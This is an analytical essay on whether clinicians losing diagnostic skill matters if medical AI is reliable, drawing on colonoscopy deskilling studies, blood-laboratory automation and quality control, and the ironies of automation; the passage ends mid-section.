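# Does clinician deskilling matter if diagnostic AI is reliable enough?

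## The question and the study that made it urgent

Diagnostic AI is software that reads medical data, such as a scan, a tissue slide or live video from an endoscope, and reports what disease it finds or where a clinician should look. Developers generally intend it as an aid, and the doctor still makes the diagnosis. But a doctor who works this way for years gets little practice working without the software, and unpractised skills tend to decay. This worry is older than AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) recounts a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, of accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. In medicine, however, the software may become better than doctors at diagnosis, in which case their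 loss of skill might not matter.

This skill loss takes several forms. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. For example, a radiologist who used to find small lung tumours starts to overlook them after five years of letting software point them out. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill in training because AI always did the task, as when a resident qualifies without ever reading a scan on her own. Mis-skilling is learning wrong habits or beliefs from an AI's errors. A trainee whose software keeps marking a harmless fold of tissue as a growth may come to mistake such folds for growths too.

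Researchers can't observe any of these directly, but they can measure unaided performance, which is how well a clinician diagnoses with the AI switched off. A drop suggests deskilling but doesn't prove it, because a tired or hurried doctor also does worse without having lost any skill. This distinction matters a good deal for the one study that turned deskilling from a theoretical concern into a news story.

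### Four endoscopy centres in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of her work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Commercial AI systems for colonoscopy analyze the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

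Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did part of their work without it. The researchers compared AI-off colonoscopies from the three months after the introduction with colonoscopies from the three months before. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to let the doctors get used to the tool. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

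Before the clinicians began using the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the result. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after exposure to the AI.

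Most press coverage left out the detection rate for colonoscopies done with the AI on, which was 25.3% (186 of 734) in the same months at the same centres. That was higher than the 22.4% on AI-off days but lower than the 28.4% the doctors had managed by themselves in the autumn, though the latter gap is small enough to be chance. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) mistakenly gives 28.4% as the rate with the AI, which makes the technology look far more useful than it was in Poland.

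### What else could explain the drop

Most of the critics' objections come from the paper's own list of limitations. The two groups of patients differed. The later group had more men (45.4% against 38.0%), which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, and for more than a third of all patients the reason for the examination is unknown. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex, but not for information that was never recorded.

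Workload is the more damaging objection. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. Doctors who do nearly twice as many examinations may well hurry. The study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel wall while drawing the instrument out, which would be the obvious check. Both of the later detection rates, with AI and without, were lower than the earlier one. Hurrying would produce this pattern by lowering detection in both groups, but so would deskilling if the AI made up for only part of it, so these rates are not enough to tell the two apart.

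Among the secondary outcomes, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which chance could explain (p = 0.071). Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.062 per colonoscopy before, 0.063 after), and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider these results difficult to reconcile with real skill loss. That seems too strong, because a doctor whose attention slackens will presumably miss small growths before large ones, and fourteen cancers are too few to support either conclusion.

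The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, lost 12.1 points. Groups that start unusually high tend to move back towards the average whatever happens to them, and Budzyń and colleagues concede that this could explain some of the decline.

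The study could also understate the loss, because its detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth that takes more effort to spot. In replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) and others, the Polish team agreed that this was possible. It also described its work as hypothesis-generating, which is a fair description.

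### Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A later study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not detect deskilling in either experienced or inexperienced doctors. (Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.) The researchers followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the three phases. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment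 for which doctor did each examination, the inexperienced group's odds of finding such a polyp were practically the same in the last phase as in the first.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Perhaps the effect is temporary and fades once the tool is gone. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the leaders of the Polish study, has speculated about a compatible explanation. In Rogelberg's account, he describes a "Google Maps effect", in which doctors grow so used to looking for the green box that without it they lack the cue to pay attention. If that is the mechanism, "deskilling" is arguably the wrong word, because a doctor who relaxes when she expects the AI back tomorrow has not lost an ability, although the patients she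 examines without it are no better off than if she had.

The Norwegian trial is a weak test in some respects. It excludes polyps under 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor is most likely to miss. Its experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A Japanese study complicates the reconciliation. Its doctors alternated between working with and without AI for three years, much as the Polish doctors did for three months. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), a letter defending the study, reports that detection held up "without evidence of deskilling". The letter also urges caution, which is warranted because, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years anyway, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill.

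The claim that routine use of AI lowers clinicians' unaided performance is plausible. One study supports it directly but is shaky, and the two studies against it also have weaknesses. It is still worth asking what would follow if the claim were true.

### "So what?"

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, responded to the Polish result by asking, "So what? Is that important?", as Rosenbluth reports in *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* His own answer was mixed. He could name skills that medicine has lost without harm, but also patients whom deskilling might endanger. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, was more concerned and wanted to know how a doctor without the skill would spot the AI's errors.

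Wachter's question is a good one because much of the alarm over the study conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that clinicians lose skill, and their performance without the AI is evidence about that. The second is that this loss harms patients. A patient whose doctor is using the AI isn't harmed merely because the doctor would do worse without it. She is harmed if the AI is unavailable that day, or if it errs and her doctor can no longer tell. The third is that the harm to some patients outweighs the AI's benefit to everyone else.

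A little arithmetic shows how far apart these claims can lie. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose doctors who start at 28.4% reach 36.5% with the AI, and sink to 22.4% without it. If *s* is the share of colonoscopies done without AI, the overall detection rate is

36.5 − 14.1*s*

and this stays above the original 28.4 as long as *s* is less than 8.1/14.1, or about 57%. On these assumptions a hospital could leave the AI off for half of its patients, with thoroughly deskilled doctors, and still find more adenomas than before. Put in the 25.3% that the Polish centres actually achieved with AI, however, and there is no value of *s* at which the hospital comes out ahead.

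Researchers disagree about which figure to believe. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate the benefit of AI. If doctors in the comparison group had been using AI on other days, their unaided work may have suffered, which would make the AI look better by comparison. A large American study partly addresses this concern because its comparison group worked at separate control facilities. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the Veterans Health Administration, and that detection rose with AI whatever the endoscopist's skill. But all of these figures count adenomas, and *Reply to Henry and East* concedes that it remains unclear whether finding more of them with AI leads to fewer cancers.

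The Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects scientists' comments on new research, published a reaction that described the ethical dispute bluntly. One side would say "who cares if more cancer is identified"; the other would answer that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. The commentator concluded from the Polish paper that AI still spots more cancers overall, which the paper does not show. Doctors found more adenomas with AI than without it in the same three months, but even with AI they found fewer than before. The dispute is still real, and it depends on how reliable the AI is.

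### What "reliable enough" can mean

People who say that deskilling will not matter once the AI is reliable enough may mean quite different things. The most modest claim is that the AI is *better on average* than the clinician, meaning that it makes fewer or less serious errors over a large number of cases. Most headlines about machines outperforming doctors report this. It leaves open whether a doctor who checks the AI's work adds anything.

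A stronger claim is that the AI is *better alone*, meaning that it does better by itself than with a clinician. A doctor who replaces the AI's diagnosis with her own will sometimes correct an error and sometimes introduce one, and if she introduces more than she corrects, the pair does worse than the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues note that in experiments, naive combinations of people and AI often do worse than the stronger of the two. Where an AI is better alone, the skill of checking its diagnoses case by case does not benefit patients on average, and the argument for preserving that skill has to rest on something else, such as the days when the AI is down.

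In the remaining sense of "reliable", an AI is *safe when it fails*. This means it fails rarely, and in ways that something other than the clinician would catch, such as a later test, an automatic check of image quality, or an audit fast enough to help the patient. The doctor's unaided skill is then no longer the final safeguard against the AI's errors.

An AI can be better than clinicians on average and still be unsafe when it fails. Suppose a hospital group checks 10,000 chest X-rays a year for lung cancer, and 200 of them show a tumour. Its radiologists find 160 of the tumours. An AI program finds 180 with no more false alarms, so the hospitals let it do the reading. But 16 of the 200 tumours are on films from a new portable machine, whose images look slightly different from the program's training data. The program misses 15 of these 16 and only 5 of the other 184, and it reports the missed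 cases as normal with its usual confidence. Nobody orders another test after a normal film, and the yearly audit shows an overall detection rate of 90%, above the radiologists' 80%, so the missed tumours go unnoticed until the patients fall ill.

Radiologists who still read films would have found about 13 of those 16, assuming they did as well on the portable machine's images as on any others. If they have lost the skill, no one finds them. The hospitals could fix this without retraining the radiologists by installing a simple check that recognises images from an unfamiliar machine and sends those patients for a CT scan. The program's accuracy would not change, but it would now be safe against this kind of failure. Reliability in this sense depends on both the program and its surroundings, so no accuracy figure for the program can establish it.

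### How professional opinion divides

In a survey of US health-care workers published in June 2026, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, according to Scientific American. Their fear is not evidence that they are losing skills, though, and Rosenbluth reports that Wachter doubts the individual doctors in Poland noticed any change in themselves. The survey percentages also don't show how many of those who worry would give up the AI to keep the skill.

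Interviews give more insight into the reasons. *Utopia versus dystopia* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 72 people who build, use or regulate medical AI or represent patients, including 22 clinicians and 17 regulatory experts. The researchers recruited for variety, so the results show the range of opinion but not how common each view is in the professions at large. The interviews also predate the current generation of systems. A few interviewees wanted no clinical work automated. A few wanted to automate everything a machine could do better, and they hardly saw deskilling as a problem because medicine had always dropped old skills for new ones. One clinician expected the stethoscope to go next. Most wanted to automate some tasks and leave others to humans, but they disagreed about which. Some would reserve tasks that call for judgement in context, and others would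 reserve tasks that involve caring for a patient face to face.

Aquino and colleagues sort the views on deskilling into "dystopian" and "utopian". The dystopians held that clinicians build expertise by working through large numbers of basic cases, so a machine that takes over those cases removes the preparation they need for difficult ones. This argument applies most strongly to trainees. The dystopians also feared automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The utopians expected doctors to become better, either because AI would help train them or because it would free them for harder and more rewarding work. Some utopians accepted that doctors would lose skills along the way and welcomed the loss.

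People's professions did not predict which side they took. A developer asked what happens in the one case in a hundred that a 99% accurate model gets wrong, while an entrepreneur said he would not worry much about deskilling so long as the benefits outweighed the downsides. Aquino and colleagues add that if doctor and AI together decide better than either could alone, the doctor's loss of skill is not a problem as long as the combination keeps working.

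## The case that losing the skill is acceptable

People who accept deskilling argue that a diagnostic skill is valuable for what it does for patients. Patients want their polyps found, and if software does that as well as a doctor, the doctor can let the skill go. Robert Wachter, who responded to the Polish study with "So what?", compares this to his own loss of a skill. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, he says that he no longer knows how to read a map, "and that's fine", because a machine does it for him.

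This view still values the skill, but only for its effects on patients. Suppose doctors who read many scans also become better at choosing which patients to scan. A doctor who stops reading scans then loses some of that ability too, which this view would count as a harm. It gives no weight to the doctor's pride in her craft, or to a feeling that a real physician ought to be able to do without the machine. Much of the disagreement is therefore over the factual question of what happens to patients once the skill is gone.

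### What it costs to refuse

Wachter calls the status quo in medicine "immoral," citing care that falls short of what people deserve, burned-out clinicians, and costs that bankrupt individuals and governments. In his view, a health system that finds AI too frightening to use keeps these problems, which is a harmful choice even if it feels like caution. A clinician writing for EBSCO, which sells decision-support software to hospitals, adds that many doctors were poor at diagnosing unusual conditions long before AI arrived.

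It is harder to say how physicians compare with AI. Margondai and colleagues cite a preprint from a Microsoft-affiliated team whose system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published cases, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the cases were extreme, and the physicians were generalists who could not search online or ask a colleague. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians in a Harvard-led comparison on tasks that included emergency triage. Developers have released much stronger models since.

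However large the gap, Wachter's argument only counts against refusing to use AI. A hospital could adopt the AI and still make its doctors practise without it. Wachter leans towards this. He thinks physicians must keep their skills because the tools aren't always available, and he suggests software that sometimes tests or coaches its user instead of giving the answer. The case for letting doctors lose the skill also has to show that keeping it leaves patients worse off in some way.

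Maintaining the skill has drawbacks. Suppose doctors stay in practice by doing a tenth of their colonoscopies without AI, and the AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, the pooled figure that the Polish team cites. Then for every 1,000 patients, about eight would go home with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Practising on stored cases would avoid this but take up working hours, which are scarce. An executive whom Tanner quotes says that hospitals lack radiologists "more than ever", and Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists could use the time they would spend on practice for patients who are waiting.

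Managers decide whether the time saved by relying on AI goes to patients, and they may prefer to employ fewer people. Saving time is therefore a good argument for accepting the loss of skill where patients are waiting and the budget stays the same, but a weak one elsewhere.

### Accuracy without an explanation

The ethicist Alex John London complains in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue the statistical methods that often outperform them. A doctor who has lost the skill of diagnosis has to rely on the AI's diagnosis, and many people find it irresponsible to act on a diagnosis that nobody can explain. London's reply to this objection starts by comparing medicine with engineering.

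A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand nearly all the causes involved. Doctors understand far fewer of the causes that affect their patients. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium steadies mood. They trusted both drugs because patients got better. Trusting a theory instead has sometimes seriously harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false.

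London points out that an experienced doctor's judgement is also opaque. She weighs a patient's age, sex and other illnesses in ways that she can't fully report, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones she acted on. If her judgement is accepted because of its results, a machine's should be accepted on the same basis. Preferring a less accurate diagnostician because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk, and he asks how they benefit in return.

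One notorious example seems to count against London's view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking fit the data because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved them. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away people who would die without it. Critics conclude that doctors should use only models they can inspect. London argues that the network could predict who would die under the usual care, but nobody had validated it for identifying who could do without that care. He would restrict each system to tasks for which its developers have demonstrated its accuracy, test it against the usual standard of care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

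London's argument is about explanation, but it extends easily to skill. If a doctor may act on a diagnosis she can't explain, she may arguably also act on one she couldn't have made. The pneumonia case is a reason for some caution, because people noticed the problem only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Checking the predictions against recorded deaths would not have revealed it, since the predictions fitted the records. A trial would have revealed it, but might have harmed the asthmatics who took part. A somewhat less accurate system might also do patients more good if their doctors understood it well enough to use it better. London would accept that this is a reason to measure what happens to patients as well as the error rate.

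### Dividing the work

Much of the worry about deskilling assumes that the doctor checks the AI's work on the same case. A stronger version of the case for accepting deskilling drops this assumption. Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology* that people and machines should have separate jobs. In *Radiology Today*, Rajpurkar explains that radiologists who see an AI's suggestions sometimes defer to them too much and sometimes dismiss valid ones.

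The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three proposed ways to divide the work. The AI can go first, for instance by summarising the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to draft the report and suggest follow-up. The department can also allocate cases, so that the AI handles some alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and both work on the rest. For example, an AI might clear the normal films and pass only the abnormal ones to the radiologist.

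Case allocation would make the loss of one skill harmless by design. If nobody asks a radiologist to clear normal films, it hardly matters that she has become slow at it. But case allocation also requires the most from the AI, which has to be both *better alone* and *safe when it fails* on the films it handles, because a film it wrongly clears never reaches a radiologist. It would also take away the routine films on which trainees build their expertise. The editorial seems to take this into account. In an example from RSNA, a trauma centre lets the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight but has the doctor go first when it is teaching residents.

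Rajpurkar and Topol don't claim that it is time for this yet. Rajpurkar says that current evidence favours neither full integration nor complete automation. He says "We're not there yet" about a general system that could do the range of work a senior resident does. They also want pilot programmes with openly shared results, and a certification scheme that examines how an AI performs in a real department.

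### Calculators, stethoscopes and open surgery

People who accept the loss often point out that it has happened before, and the calculator is a familiar example. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) pooled 53 studies in which some pupils used calculators in lessons. On tests without a calculator, weaker pupils who had used one in lessons did better at paper-and-pencil work than similar pupils who hadn't. The calculation skills of strong pupils, and of average pupils up to about age 14, were neither better nor worse. Problem-solving improved in every grade. Margondai and colleagues cite two published meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 studies, with results in the same direction.

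Calculators replaced long written sums, but schools deliberately kept teaching much of the rest of arithmetic. A 2018 evidence review, quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, found that calculators can improve unaided arithmetic when teachers build them into lessons, but advised against daily use in primary school. Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* says that pupils must still learn their number facts. England went further and banned calculators from its national tests for 11-year-olds from 2014, according to *Calculators 'a plus' for young mathematicians after all*.

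This precedent for accepting deskilling is weaker than it looks. The pupils in Ellington's studies still received ordinary mathematics teaching and mostly kept their skills, which suggests that a tool need not destroy a skill if people keep teaching it. The studies provide little evidence about whether losing the skills would have mattered. They also concern learners, so they bear on never-skilling. Ellington had too little data for a firm answer on whether people retain a skill over time, which is the question for an endoscopist with 28 years of experience.

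Doctors have lost real skill with the stethoscope. When portable ultrasound reached the bedside, medical educators worried that doctors would also forget how to examine the heart, or how to detect fluid in the abdomen by tapping and feeling. The EBSCO writer, who is fond of the physical examination, concedes that it is "notoriously bad" at showing how well the heart's main chamber pumps, and that the classic signs of abdominal fluid miss many cases. These skills had been eroding for years before ultrasound, and the writer now uses ultrasound to teach what remains useful in them. Ultrasound replaced rather poor signs with a picture, and few patients will regret it. But doctors still have to interpret the picture, so a closer parallel to diagnostic AI would be a device that reported heart failure without giving them anything to interpret.

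Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, offers the example of open surgery. According to Tanner, Chehade used to worry that younger surgeons trained in laparoscopic (keyhole) and robotic techniques wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix things if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, "they don't need to open the belly", because the newer techniques became good enough to handle many of the complications too.

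Some patients presumably still need open surgery, since the new technique can replace it in many cases but not all. Younger surgeons were also losing the old skill before the new technique could replace it, so patients who had complications in those years had to rely on whichever older surgeon was around. Chehade is confident that people are smart enough to find solutions, but he adds that they have to work towards them. His story is also one surgeon's recollection, without figures for how those patients fared.

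### How blood laboratories gave up the microscope

The clinical laboratory is a better precedent, because machines there took over work that people had done by looking and judging. A *differential* sorts the white cells in a blood sample by type. Technologists used to do this by eye, from a film of blood on a glass slide, but analysers do it now. Most institutions no longer examine a film from every sample, according to *Comparison of haematological parameters determined by the Sysmex KX*.

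Someone still has to decide which samples need a person. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* (Roland, Yakimec and colleagues, 2022) lists the rules at a Vancouver hospital that runs around 340,000 blood counts a year. Software between the analyser and the laboratory's records holds a result back if a rule applies. Some rules cover extreme values, such as fewer than 100 billion platelets per litre in a patient with no earlier result. Others apply when the analyser flags possible immature or abnormal cells. A third group compares the result with the patient's earlier ones. The average size of a person's red cells changes slowly, so a jump within 60 days suggests a bad measurement or a mislabelled tube. If no rule applies, the software releases the result without anyone looking at it, as happened with 88.3% of the counts with a differential.

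The Vancouver laboratory also chose to have its staff mostly stop examining unusually small red cells, which are generally caused by iron deficiency, chronic disease or an inherited condition called thalassaemia. When they are the only abnormality, the software now adds a standard comment listing the likely causes, and nobody makes a slide. This saves about 500 slides and 83 hours of technologists' time a month. Roland and colleagues describe the finding as common but low-stakes, so it is sensible to let staff lose practice at examining it.

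When the software holds a sample back, a technologist may examine the film and refer it to a pathologist if it is difficult. Brown, Simonds and Mosse (2026), in *Improving laboratory criteria to reduce unnecessary peripheral blood smear reviews by pathologists*, studied 18 months of these referrals at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Pathologists there reviewed 1,782 films, about 0.18% of all counts and 3.9% of the films that technologists had examined after a flag. This implies about 990,000 counts and 46,000 examinations by technologists. The pathologists changed or added to the technologist's reading in 195 cases (11%), and 105 of these changes probably mattered for the patient's care.

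Some reasons for referral were much more useful than others. Three of the laboratory's rules sent films to a pathologist solely because a number was too high or too low. These rules led to 374 reviews and no changes, so the laboratory dropped them. But when a technologist referred a film because she couldn't identify a cell, the pathologist changed the reading 77% of the time, and about half of these reviews probably affected care. A technologist must know blood cells well to notice that one looks odd. The laboratory can leave most samples to the machine partly because it still employs people who can do this.

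Flags deal with individual samples. To check the analyser itself, laboratories run control samples whose values they already know. According to *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024), staff run these controls every day and plot the results on a Levey–Jennings chart, which has lines at one, two and three standard deviations from the expected value. The Westgard rules define which patterns on the chart indicate a problem. Suppose a control should read 120 grams of haemoglobin per litre, with a standard deviation of 1. A single reading of 124 is more than three standard deviations out, so staff stop the analyser. They also stop it after four readings in a row of 121.5, because although none of these would be alarming by itself, together they suggest that the analyser has drifted.

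Stricter rules aren't always better. If staff stopped at any reading more than two standard deviations from the mean, a test with two control samples would give a false alarm 8.9% of the time. A laboratory with twenty such tests would have at least one false alarm in most rounds of controls, and people soon learn to ignore alarms that are so often false.

When a control fails, staff open a fresh vial in case the old one had spoiled. If the fresh one fails too, they stop reporting results and look for the cause. After fixing it, they retest patients' samples in batches of ten, working backwards until they reach a batch in which nothing needs correcting. This is a good system, but it can miss brief faults, such as a clot in a pipette that spoils a few samples and is gone before the next control. Gruber and colleagues also believe that many laboratories apply sound quality control too little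 or not at all.

Outsiders check the laboratory as well. In the United States, approved programmes send each laboratory test samples, usually three times a year, and grade its answers, according to *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees laboratories. The regulation for blood tests, which FindLaw reproduces, requires at least five samples each time, with values covering the range a laboratory would expect in its patients. Laboratories must also identify cells, which tests how well people recognise them as well as how well the machines work. A laboratory normally has to get four out of five answers right, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*.

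Meanwhile, fewer people kept the manual skill. *Comparison of haematological parameters determined by the Sysmex KX* describes the merging of separate laboratories into central ones and a dramatic fall in the number of laboratory technologists, which it attributes to automation and pressure on costs. Laboratories evidently used much of the time the machines saved to employ fewer people. *Performance of automated slidemakers and stainers in a working laboratory environment* notes that the remaining staff examine fewer films, most of them abnormal. They also seem to have lost some of their skill after this first round of automation, and *Performance evaluation and relevance of the CellaVision™ DM96 system in routine analysis* mentions declining proficiency at reading cells as one reason to automate the reading of films as well.

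### How far the comparison reaches

It was acceptable for blood laboratories to lose so much manual skill because their work has five features. The task has a fixed specification, people can establish the right answer without relying on the machine, failures are usually noticeable, quality control is routine, and a group of experts remains for the samples that the machine can't handle. Together, these features make an analyser safe, or nearly safe, when it fails. Diagnostic AI has them to very different degrees.

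| Property | Blood analyser | AI that looks for one disease in a standard image | AI that suggests diagnoses for a whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Independent answer | Yes for counts, less so for odd cells | Often, from a biopsy or a specialist's examination | Sometimes only another opinion |
| Visible failures | Many, through flags | False alarms yes, misses rarely | Few |
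| Routine quality control | Daily controls and outside samples | Feasible, but stored images are not enough | No obvious control sample |
| Remaining experts | Fewer, still in practice | Many for now | Many for now |

Even the analyser doesn't have a perfect record in the table's first column. Experts who classify white cells by eye differ widely, as *Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* points out, so for an unusual cell the independent answer may depend on whom one asks. The analyser's flagging rules can also miss disease. In *Assessment of International Consensus Group for Haematology smear review rules*, Vaughan, Alli and colleagues (2018) applied a widely used set of these rules to 153 blood samples from malaria patients in Johannesburg. The rules flagged 132, including all the severe cases, and missed 21. Laboratories and doctors make up for such misses with information that isn't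 in the sample. At Vanderbilt, for example, a standing protocol sends films from high-risk patients to a pathologist to rule out malaria, even if no other rule applies. The analyser's safety is very good, but nobody has measured it fully. Brown and colleagues admit that they couldn't count the dangerous films that never reached a pathologist, because they studied only the ones that did.

Software that examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease works under conditions close to those of laboratory testing. The question is always the same, the camera can be standard, and an eye specialist can examine the same patient to check the answer. Regulators have cleared a few such systems to work without a physician reading the image. Programs that sort photographs of blood cells also work under similar conditions, since they run in laboratories that already have the controls and the experts.

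Laboratory quality control is harder to copy than it looks, though. A laboratory's control sample goes through the whole process, so it reveals a stale reagent or a dirty pipette. Most image-reading programs give the same answer to the same stored picture every time. If a hospital ran a hundred old X-rays through its AI each morning, it could confirm that the software hadn't changed, but it wouldn't detect a change in the patients or the scanner. The chest X-ray program in the earlier example, which missed tumours on films from a new portable machine, would have passed this test every day. A better equivalent would be to check the AI's answers on a steady sample of current cases, including ones it called normal, against diagnoses established by other means. Hospitals can do this, but it costs money and requires people who can still read films.

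Only some of the mistakes colonoscopy AI makes are discovered soon after the procedure. If it draws a box around something harmless and the doctor removes it, the pathologist's report reveals the mistake. But an adenoma that both the AI and the doctor miss goes undetected until a later examination finds it or the patient develops cancer.

Unlike laboratory automation, an AI that suggests diagnoses for a whole case can be asked anything, and success with one kind of question doesn't carry over to another. AAMC reports that OpenEvidence, a tool that many American doctors consult, scored 100% on the national medical licensing examination but answered only about a third of complex specialist questions correctly in a pilot study. For many complaints, such as a headache that goes away after a week, no test ever establishes the correct diagnosis. A wrong suggestion can also be as fluent as a right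 one, with no obvious warning sign such as an implausible platelet count. Margondai and colleagues add that generative AI might not turn out as well as the calculator did, because earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to put their own thoughts together, whereas generative AI does that for them. They call this a hypothesis with limited support so far.

People who accept the loss can fairly reply that the unaided doctor would fail the same test. She has no fixed specification, and nobody checks her with a control patient each morning. She is unaware of most of the cancers she misses and may never hear of them. London similarly says that a computer system's reliability is far easier to measure and improve than that of the network in a clinician's head. If medicine has lived with doctors who fail the test, it can't reject AI merely for failing it too.

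This shows that AI doesn't have to be as reliable as a blood analyser before anyone uses it, but it leaves open whether doctors may lose the skill. A hospital that uses an imperfect AI alongside competent doctors has two imperfect safeguards, and if the doctors lose their competence it has one. How much that matters depends on how often the doctors would have caught what the AI missed. A doctor who is wrong in the same cases as the AI, or who can't tell when to trust her own judgment, adds little, so it matters little if she loses the skill.

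A second answer is that institutions can build the missing properties, as laboratories did. Many laboratories didn't have to take part in proficiency testing before 1988, and MLO reports that scores have gradually improved under the present rules, most of all among laboratories that were new to it. Hospitals and regulators could do the same for diagnostic AI, with outside test cases, continuous sampling and clear limits on what each system is for. That would make deskilling acceptable for more and more tasks, but only once the checks were in place, and doctors can lose a skill faster than a regulator can set up a testing scheme. Laboratories also automated before their checks were perfect, but they never gave up microscopy entirely. Decades after analysers took over the counting, *Real-World Application of Digital Morphology Analyzers* still describes microscopic examination as essential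 and highly dependent on experienced staff.

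## The case that expertise must be kept

Blood laboratories still employ people who can read a slide, and those who want doctors to keep diagnosing think medicine should be at least as careful to preserve its other skills. Only some of their reasons depend on AI making mistakes, and a reader can reject one reason and accept the rest.

### Supervising a machine takes the skill it replaced

Omer Ahmad, who wrote the editorial on the Polish study, asked, "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" He thinks AI, unlike the stethoscope, needs long-term oversight. Rosenbluth reports his reasoning that developers train an algorithm for a particular moment, so it may perform worse as conditions change. Even different overhead lighting, he says, can make the results "go completely wrong and haywire". Someone has to notice these failures, and hospitals count on doctors to do it.

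The argument is much older than medical AI. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants where computers had taken over process control from human operators. Engineers automate such work because they consider people slow and unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so operators must still handle everything else, including emergencies. Operators must now also watch the computer and take over when it fails.

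An operator who takes over from automation needs a skill that she used to maintain by doing the routine work. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of watching the automation, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. She also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment, which manual operators used to get by arriving fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift. And she takes over when something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

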